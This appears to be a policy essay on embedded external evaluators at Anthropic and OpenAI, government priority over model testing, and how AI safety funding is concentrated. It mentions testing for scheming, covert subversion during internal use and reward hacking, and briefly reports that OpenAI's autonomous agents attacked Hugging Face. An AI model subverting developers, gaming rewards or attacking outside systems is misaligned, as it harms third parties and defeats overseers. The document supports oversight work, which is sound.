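An AI company can also let outsiders check its safety claims by bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to non-public models or records. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators have mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but a model can do damage earlier, while its developer is still training it or using it internally. In Apollo's example, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors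 cover every place where it uses a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal gaps in those procedures.

### Five tests of independence

Companies give this access to very few groups, so it matters how far those groups are free of the company. Five separate questions help to establish this:

- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope of the work?
- Who may edit or delay the report?
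- Who can end the access?

Banking shows why the questions need separate answers. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. National banks in the United States pay the fees that fund their main supervisor, so an examiner looks weak on the second question. But the government picks the examiner, the law sets the examiner's powers, and a bank can't remove an examiner because it dislikes a finding. METR, the nonprofit now working inside Anthropic, is in nearly the opposite position, since it takes no fee but works there with Anthropic's permission.

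An evaluator who could lose access has a reason to soften a finding, even if nobody has made a threat. If the company sets the scope, even an honest evaluator can publish an accurate report on the wrong question.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how Anthropic trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first step on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues, according to IT之家's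 *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

Anthropic published criteria for evaluators, including expertise in testing frontier models and holding no equity in Anthropic, but it also decides who meets them. It chose METR, is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. It does accept free access to their models, which it says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The blogger SE Gyges objects that this access is worth a lot of money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had financed. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone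 intended the money for METR.

The free model use seems hard to avoid, since an evaluator has to run the model to test it. It is a bigger concern when it supports other research for which METR would otherwise have to pay. The link through Coefficient Giving is indirect, and a rule against such links would exclude much of the field, because many of the main safety funders have wealth tied to AI.

The five questions don't cover one of Gyges's strongest points. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove, which lets readers take the conflict into account but doesn't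 eliminate it.

The announced terms on editing are fairly good. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

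METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the October announcement described, so the assessment may have had separate terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

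METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the conclusion. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because other experts are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already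 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months after the May criticism, so it evidently tolerates some criticism. It has not yet faced the harder test of a finding that would block a major product or frighten investors. According to IT之家, Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures.

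Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had. The terms partly answer this complaint because Anthropic has given up its veto over publication, but METR's access still depends on the company's consent. Staffing is another limit. Six of METR's roughly 35 employees are at Anthropic, examining a company with thousands of staff. They can investigate selected questions in depth but can't keep track of everything Anthropic does.

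### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems too. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety argument is wrong.

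OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first participants on 16 November. They were Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo is examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it if they did.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.
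- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may choose its own priorities and experiments within that run.
- Goodfire is analysing models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and correct training.

The terms that Apollo and Transluce have published can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
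|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each embedded staff member |
| Who pays | No fee | OpenAI provides tools and compute | No fee, but OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | Four claims, using selected models and records | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models |
| Edits | Redactions in preset categories, no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
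| How long | Ongoing, with Anthropic's consent | Four months | Six weeks |

These terms are much better than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated anything they learned from an unreleased model as confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain what they had agreed to. OpenAI offered all testers payment that did not depend on their results, and some declined it.

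Transluce has editorial control of its report. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

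However, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public can test released models to some extent, but it has no other way to learn about internal ones. Transluce's most valuable findings might therefore reach nobody outside the company's management except the committee. The committee is supposed to be independent, but it belongs to the foundation side of the same organisation.

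Apollo has a different restriction. It can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and employees' honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report when the only evidence is an employee's word.

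Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it resembles contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps correct a training run isn't in a good position to certify it afterwards, for much the same reason that the Alignment Project kept its Research Sponsors off the review panel.

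### "Employee-like access"

OpenAI's published terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx added that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

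Conversations matter because assessors can only request records they know exist. An engineer might mention over lunch that a strange result led the team to restart a training run, and the assessor could then ask for the logs. If assessors work from a list of approved contacts, they are more likely to hear about such records when OpenAI has already guessed who knows something important.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on such assurances, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

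This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't address the charge that Altman promised something else. OpenAI instead presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets that weaker promise. He also welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

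Apollo's own complaints are more serious than those of outside critics, because Apollo agreed to the terms and knows them best. It had set out its requirements in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

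The narrow scope is a particular problem for one of the four claims Apollo is assessing, which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this claim, but supporting it requires broad coverage. If a model had attempted subversion in five internal sessions and Apollo could inspect a random 10% of all sessions, the chance of missing all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If Apollo could inspect a random half of all sessions, the chance would be about 3%. The chance could be higher in either case if OpenAI chose the sample, because all five sessions might be among those Apollo can't see.

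Apollo could have refused the work, but by accepting it, Apollo will learn something about OpenAI's training that no outsider knew. The effort is substantial, with six people working for four months. The risk is that OpenAI can cite Apollo's presence as evidence of openness even if the final report is inconclusive. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's comments suggest that Apollo intends to use that right.

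### Government priority over access

Governments can also affect who tests a model. Britain's AI Security Institute had typically tested leading models before their release. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to sources who spoke to Politico. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

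A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That explanation does not fit well with the institute's record of testing models before release, unless US agencies had usually finished first. It was also the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The institute had not lost all access by December. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which it published that month, describes tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. A British body could therefore still study at least one leading American model before the public could use it. This doesn't show that Washington had dropped its request, because US agencies may have tested the model first.

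The institute does very well on the first two tests of independence, because the British government chose it to do this work and taxpayers fund it. It is much weaker on the last, because a company can refuse to provide a model and a foreign government can ask it to refuse. The institute could not have avoided this by hiring better staff or spending more money. Researchers who rely on the institute for information about new models share this risk, as do university groups that hope to get access to those models through it.

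US officials may have good reasons to test models first. If a model can find serious weaknesses in computer systems, they might want to protect their own networks before another country's testers see what it can do. A short delay would do the institute little harm if it still had enough time to test before release. But the September models were already on sale when the story appeared, so the institute had lost the chance to influence their release.

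### When privileged access helps other researchers

An evaluator becomes a channel for the wider field when its access lets other researchers do work they could not otherwise do. It can do this by publishing methods, bringing in outside staff or sharing data.

Published methods are the easiest to pass on. Apollo will publish two reports from its pilot with their methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. Its earlier work with OpenAI tested training meant to prevent scheming and examined how models behave when they detect that they are being evaluated. A university group could try the same methods on an open-weight model, but nobody outside a company can repeat a test that depends on tools that exist only inside it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging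 Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Transluce also builds open tools for studying how AI agents behave, and says it supports efforts to expand access for other researchers. Its experience inside OpenAI could improve those tools even if every transcript stays confidential.

Outside researchers could gain much more by joining an evaluator's team. An academic who studies deception, for example, could spend two months testing an idea on an unreleased model and return to the university knowing which methods had failed, though not free to reveal everything. But OpenAI reviews Transluce's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so an evaluator can't invite whomever it likes. A small team with only six weeks also has little time to train a visitor.

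The terms are strictest about sharing data, which would help the most people. Transluce will see many transcripts from OpenAI's training and testing. A few thousand of them, with confidential details removed, might be enough for dozens of groups to study how misbehaviour develops. But OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and results from internal-only models can't be published at all. A company that wants to support the wider field could agree on a sample for release at the start, which would be easier than negotiating over each transcript at the end of the project, when both sides know which ones are embarrassing.

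So far, these arrangements mostly give other researchers reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which few outsiders could have compared. Such reports are valuable because they can change what people study. For example, an academic who learns from one that a certain kind of failure is common can look for it in open-weight models.

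### Whether to disclose special access

Evaluators differ in what they disclose about privileged access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its policy covers non-public access, relationships with companies and funding. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. Apollo and Transluce put more emphasis on announcing their terms before the work is finished.

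There are good reasons for secrecy. If rivals learn that an evaluator has started testing a model, they can guess when it will come out. If thieves learn of the testing, they know whose accounts to attack. A company might also share less, or share later, if every conversation with an evaluator could become news.

The main argument for disclosure is that silence is hard to interpret. If an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, it may have found no problems, had no access, or found something it can't discuss. Secrecy also weakens other groups' bargaining position, since they can't ask for terms they don't know exist. And it makes the system harder to study, since surveys such as Charnock and colleagues' can count only access that has been made public.

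Much of the disagreement is about timing, so the two sides are closer than they seem. METR keeps current work secret but publishes a statement about redactions with its reports. A sensible compromise would let evaluators hide their access until a model's release or a date fixed in advance, and then have them disclose who had access, for how long, on what terms, and which requests the company refused. Without a fixed date, a company could delay the disclosure by postponing the release.

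This compromise doesn't cover access that never leads to a report. For example, a company might let a safety group use an unreleased model as a research assistant. That would help the group considerably and give it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Readers of the group's other work should know about this access for the same reason they should know who funds the group. The group could disclose that it receives special access without naming the model, which would reveal very little to the company's competitors.

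### What legal power changes

Researchers who study social media faced a similar problem earlier. In 2018 the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded an intermediary, Social Science One, to give academics access to Facebook's data. Its protections were unusually strong. Academics selected the projects, charitable foundations paid for them, and Facebook had no right to approve papers before publication.

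Facebook still controlled the data. It struggled to deliver what it had promised while protecting privacy, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw because it had provided so little. In February 2020 Facebook released a large dataset on about 38 million web links that people had shared, adding random noise to protect individuals. In 2021 it admitted that it had mistakenly left out about half of its American users, those without clear political leanings. Some researchers had spent months analysing the faulty data and had no independent way to notice the error.

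By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal route to non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the request, it sends the platform a formal demand for the data. Detailed rules for this route took effect in October 2025.

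| | Social Science One | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Academics | A regulator, using criteria in the law |
| Who pays | Charitable foundations | Researchers find their own funding and disclose it |
| Scope | Academics proposed projects, but Facebook decided what data to supply | Researchers propose it, within the systemic risks that the Act covers, and the regulator decides |
| Edits and delays | No veto over papers, but Facebook could delay the data | The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, and researchers must publish their results free of charge |
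| Who can end it | Facebook, by not supplying data | The regulator, if the researcher no longer meets the criteria |

Social Science One scored better on tests of independence covering choice, payment and editing than any of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI. It still ran into trouble because one party could withhold what everyone else needed. Good scores on some tests therefore don't make up for a very bad score on another.

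Article 40 requires a platform to justify refusing access. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create serious risks to security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides, and a platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Facebook never had to give such reasons, and AI companies that grant access voluntarily don't either.

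A legal right to access would not solve every problem. Researchers have to know what data exists before they can ask for it, regulators can be slow, and a platform can accidentally supply faulty data whether or not the law requires it to share. Article 40 also covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and not general research on how a platform works. A similar law for AI would need its own definition of acceptable research, and a narrow one might admit researchers who test for dangerous abilities but exclude those who want to study how models learn.

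Somebody with access to a powerful model could also misuse or steal it, a risk that a table of shared links does not carry. An AI law would therefore need stricter vetting, and probably on-site work or the technical protections that companies are now testing. A law modelled on Article 40 would have a regulator approve evaluators, whereas the EU's voluntary Code of Practice leaves the criteria to companies. Under such a law, METR could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked without risking its access, and a group unknown to Anthropic could apply for access too.

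## Whether intermediaries widen or concentrate safety research

Until a law gives outsiders a right to apply for access to AI models, researchers who need compute or a closed model depend largely on companies and intermediaries. Whether intermediaries widen the field depends partly on whether widening means increasing the number and variety of people who can do safety research (breadth of participation) or how much those people can do with a model (depth of access). Depth of access ranges from sending a model prompts to retraining it or studying it before release.

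A programme can broaden participation in safety research without deepening access to models, or the reverse. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) notes that Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Anthropic has also given six METR staff access close to an employee's. Another 10,000 seats would not let anyone study an unreleased model, while giving six more evaluators near-employee access would barely change who takes part in the field.

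### The argument for widening

The case that intermediaries widen safety research has four premises:

1. Capable researchers outside the AI companies lack compute or model access.
2. Intermediaries get these resources to them.
3. The recipients would not have had the resources otherwise.
4. What they receive is enough for frontier-relevant work, meaning research whose results depend on, or carry over to, the strongest current models.

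All four conditions have to hold for an intermediary to widen safety research. Free GPU-hours, for example, do not widen it if they go to people who already had plenty of compute, or if there are too few for the experiments that matter.

### Whether compute is what researchers lack

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Georgetown University think tank CSET asked American AI researchers what held their work back and found that compute was not the main constraint. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the detailed results from 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy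 compute.

Although 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. The heaviest compute users worried most about future shortages. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers on their most demanding projects, though their GPUs may have been slower.

A smaller survey in April 2024, reported in *$100K or 100 Days*, found more frustration. It is also the source of the estimate that a typical academic can use four GPUs at a time. Khandelwal and colleagues got 50 responses from 35 institutions, and 66% of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. At 41% of respondents' institutions, researchers could not run one job across several servers, which rules out models too large for a single server. Renting was a way around this limit,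 but reserving a machine with eight A100 GPUs from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, while buying one cost less than $200,000. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so researchers who were unhappy with their compute may have been more likely to respond.

More recent studies compare papers' GPU use with their influence. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper but a mean of 46, because a few projects used far more than the rest. Papers with more GPUs tended to get slightly more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports a similarly weak link in language research. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of all reported GPU capability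 but only 27–32% of citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in citation percentile.

These comparisons leave out experiments that nobody could run. A group that couldn't load a very large model may have written a good paper about a small one instead, and the data would include only that paper. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a result makes powerful models safer, because they measure attention from other researchers.

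The shortage of compute therefore seems real for a minority of researchers, especially those who need large models, and less serious for many others. None of these studies reports results for safety researchers separately or measures the lack of access to closed models.

If talent is often scarcer than compute, free compute may mainly help groups that already have good engineers. CSET warned that well-meant attempts to provide large-scale compute could worsen existing inequalities.

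### Whether the resources reach new people

Use of shared American computers was heavily concentrated before the current AI programmes began. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the official category for the most research-active, made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The average R1 user consumed only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere, so the gap came mostly from who had an account rather than how heavily each person used it.

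R1 universities probably employ most of the country's active researchers, so even a fair system would give them a large share. A better test would compare each type of institution's share with its number of qualified people, but Allen and Taufer don't provide those numbers. They do show that spending on computing research is unequal even among R1 universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to strengthen weaker research systems, and $14.9 million elsewhere.

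An award of compute or model access doesn't guarantee that the recipient can use it. Lavinda examined ten programmes that offered academics AI models or compute in September 2026, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes for outside researchers and the NAIRR pilot. Five accepted only certain types of institution, and six did not state how long access would last.

Lavinda, a chemist, also followed one award of 25 seats at an American university, where staff had to consult the IT department before getting even free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking for permission, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket. One case can't show how common such delays are, but researchers at a university with a clear approval process could start work within days, while an award at another university might expire before anyone made a decision.

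### Whether the work would have happened anyway

For any one recipient, the additionality of an award is

additionality = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is what the researcher produces with the award and Y₀ is what the same researcher would have produced without it. Nobody can observe Y₀ for a researcher who got the award, so funders have to estimate it.

An intermediary can support many more projects than it adds. Suppose a fund supports 100 projects. Without its help, 60 would have found other resources, 25 would have gone ahead at half the scale, and 15 would not have happened. The fund's annual report will list 100 projects, but the fund has added the equivalent of 15 + (25 × 0.5) = 27.5.

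In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, whether AI safety organisations such as the nonprofit Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy. Berger answered that they clearly would not. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

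Berger has a stake in the answer, but it is plausible for an organisation that relies so heavily on grants. Even so, not all of Redwood's research is necessarily additional, because some of its staff might otherwise have studied safety at a university or an AI company. A company's own employees, though, would have been less credible investigators of its accident.

Claims about smaller awards are harder to believe without data, because a professor with one grant often has others. A funder could compare its winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project, for example, could follow its 60 winning projects and 41 rejected finalists. If about half of each group would have published relevant work without the award, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points, so the fund could reliably detect only an effect of 20 points or more. Several funders would have to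 pool their records to measure smaller effects.

An award can also lead to research outside the funded project. A professor who receives free GPU-hours might spend the money saved on another student, whose work doesn't involve the GPUs. Comparing only the funded projects would miss that student's research, whether it adds to safety work or means that a safety fund has in effect paid for research on another subject.

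Few programmes collect even basic information. Seven of the ten in Lavinda's sample reported at most the number of awards, and nothing else about use or results.

### Whether it is enough for frontier-relevant work

Researchers with modest resources have produced results about the strongest models of their day, such as the attack that Zou, Kolter and colleagues used against GPT-4. These examples show that the resources intermediaries provide are enough for some research relevant to frontier models, but they don't show how much of the important research can be done this way.

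Outsiders are unlikely to match the companies' volume of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company and assumes that it uses 50% of its compute to develop more capable AI, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. With that split, a company with a million GPUs would give its safety researchers 50,000, more than nine times as many as Isambard-AI has.

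How much access safety researchers need depends on the question they are studying. A researcher with a new way to detect deception can test it on an open-weight model using a few dozen GPUs. Testing whether a safety method survives a company's entire training process takes far more compute, plus the company's data and code. Outsiders can therefore do much interpretability and behavioural research with open-weight models and modest compute, but not work that depends on unreleased models or full-scale training. They may also fall behind company researchers in the AI assistance they can use, a concern raised in the argument for model access parity.

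### The argument for concentration

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. A few bodies decide who gets money, compute and access.
2. Those bodies share funders, advisers and ideas about good research.
3. Early recipients build the record that wins later awards.
4. The most valuable access goes to the fewest people.

Supporters of intermediaries can reply to all these objections that AI companies would otherwise choose the recipients alone. This argument is strong for money and ordinary compute, because if public programmes and charitable funders disappeared, researchers without large university budgets would depend far more on schemes such as OpenAI's credits. It is weak for unreleased models, because the companies already choose who sees them. Company control is also not the only alternative to today's intermediaries, since a government could fund more universities directly or create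 a legal right to access.

### Counting independent deciders

Manifund, a platform that also makes grants, regularly updates its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the best public record of who gives money. Coefficient gave about $409 million in 2025, or 72% of the total for the eight funders with a positive figure. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, came next with $60 million.

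A single index can summarise such figures. Economists measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 when one body makes every decision and 1/n when n bodies have equal shares, so 1/H gives the number of equal deciders that would produce the same H.

Suppose that four deciders control 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of awards. Their index, the sum of their squared shares, is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the largest two follow one funder's list, they count as a single decider with 70%, and the index is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Merging deciders with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, so links between large deciders raise it much more than links between small ones. Partial agreement also raises the index. If the decider with 30% follows the largest for half of its own awards, the shares become 55%, 15%, 20% and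 10%, and the index is 0.375.

The table applies the same calculation to Manifund's figures.

| Case | Index | Equivalent number of equal deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Example: four independent deciders | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| Example: largest two follow one list | 0.54 | 1.85 |
| AI safety funders, 2025 | 0.54 | 1.85 |
| AI safety funders, expected 2026 | 0.33 | 3.03 |
| Expected 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 0.42 | 2.40 |

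The index's fall from 0.54 to 0.33 suggests that funding decisions are becoming less concentrated. However, the largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its entry can lower the index without making researchers less dependent on AI companies. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

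The figures are rough because Manifund's 2026 total for Coefficient covers all catastrophic risks, some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and the 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation is missing. The list covers all kinds of safety work, including policy. Nobody has published comparable figures for compute. The index for access to one company's unreleased models is 1.

Counting organisations can also understate how many people make funding decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, used 12 part-time recommenders in its main 2026 round. Around 40 other people each have $400,000–500,000 for faster grants. But the organisation that runs the process also has influence. Its chief executive acknowledged that problems in 2026 had held back some applications that evaluators had recommended funding.

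### Whether more funders would be better

In *two coefficient givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026), the philanthropy adviser Jack Lewars argues that donors should build rivals to Coefficient instead of making it larger. Lewars compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, and proposes testing whether another funder could replace a nonprofit's main funder if it withdrew. Redwood would have trouble passing this test, since its $36 million grant was slightly larger than the total of SFF's 88 grants in 2025.

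Lewars worries about a dominant funder's influence as well as the risk that it suddenly withdraws. In strategy meetings, Lewars has heard organisations ask "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A dominant funder can therefore influence projects that nobody has asked it to fund. Its blind spots also matter more, because the applicants it rejects have few other funders to approach.

The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several funders can back a project alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic one. If each funder wrongly approves a harmful project 10% of the time and wrongly rejects a good one 50% of the time, going from one funder to five independent ones raises the chance that a harmful project is funded from 10% to 41%. But it also raises the chance that a good project is funded from 50% to 97%.

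Having more funders helps more where mistakes do little harm, as in most interpretability research, than where a project could spread a dangerous method. Lewars thinks a few professional funders who discuss their decisions would avoid much of the danger, whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. New funders would also add running costs, and they might hire from the same small group of grantmakers and repeat their opinions. Lewars runs an advisory firm and manages a fund that could benefit from the advice, and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

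### Shared donors, advisers and ideas

Some apparently separate funders already share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He and Tallinn are both backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. Counting Moskovitz's money at SFF and Lightcone Commons as part of Coefficient's share raises the 2026 index only from 0.33 to about 0.35, because Coefficient is much larger than the other funders.

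Advisers overlap as well. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and both funders back the Alignment Project. FAR.AI receives SFF money and is one of the outside organisations SFF consults on disputed grants, though their opinions are not binding. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that five positive decisions may reflect far fewer than five independent judgements.

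It is harder to show that funders impose their ideas of good research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical area of safety research, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Funders might have caused part of this shift, but the arrival of chatbots that people could attack also contributed. The 2020 figure may be unreliable, since it could reflect only six papers out of 34.

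*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how funding could favour certain methods. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A $1,000 credit grant can therefore cover an entire computational study but only a tiny part of a study with people. The paper lists the Alignment Project among grants aimed mainly at technical safety, although that fund has also supported economists. If funders share a preference for technical work, they could all miss the same important question about how people use AI.

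### How one award leads to another

Allen and Taufer describe a cycle in which universities with more staff and equipment win more awards, which pay for the staff and equipment that help them win again. Luck alone can start this cycle. Suppose two equally good groups each have a 10% chance of winning an award in any round, and a first win raises a group's chance to 30% from then on. If only one group wins the first round, it can expect 1.5 awards over the next five rounds, while the other can expect about 0.7.

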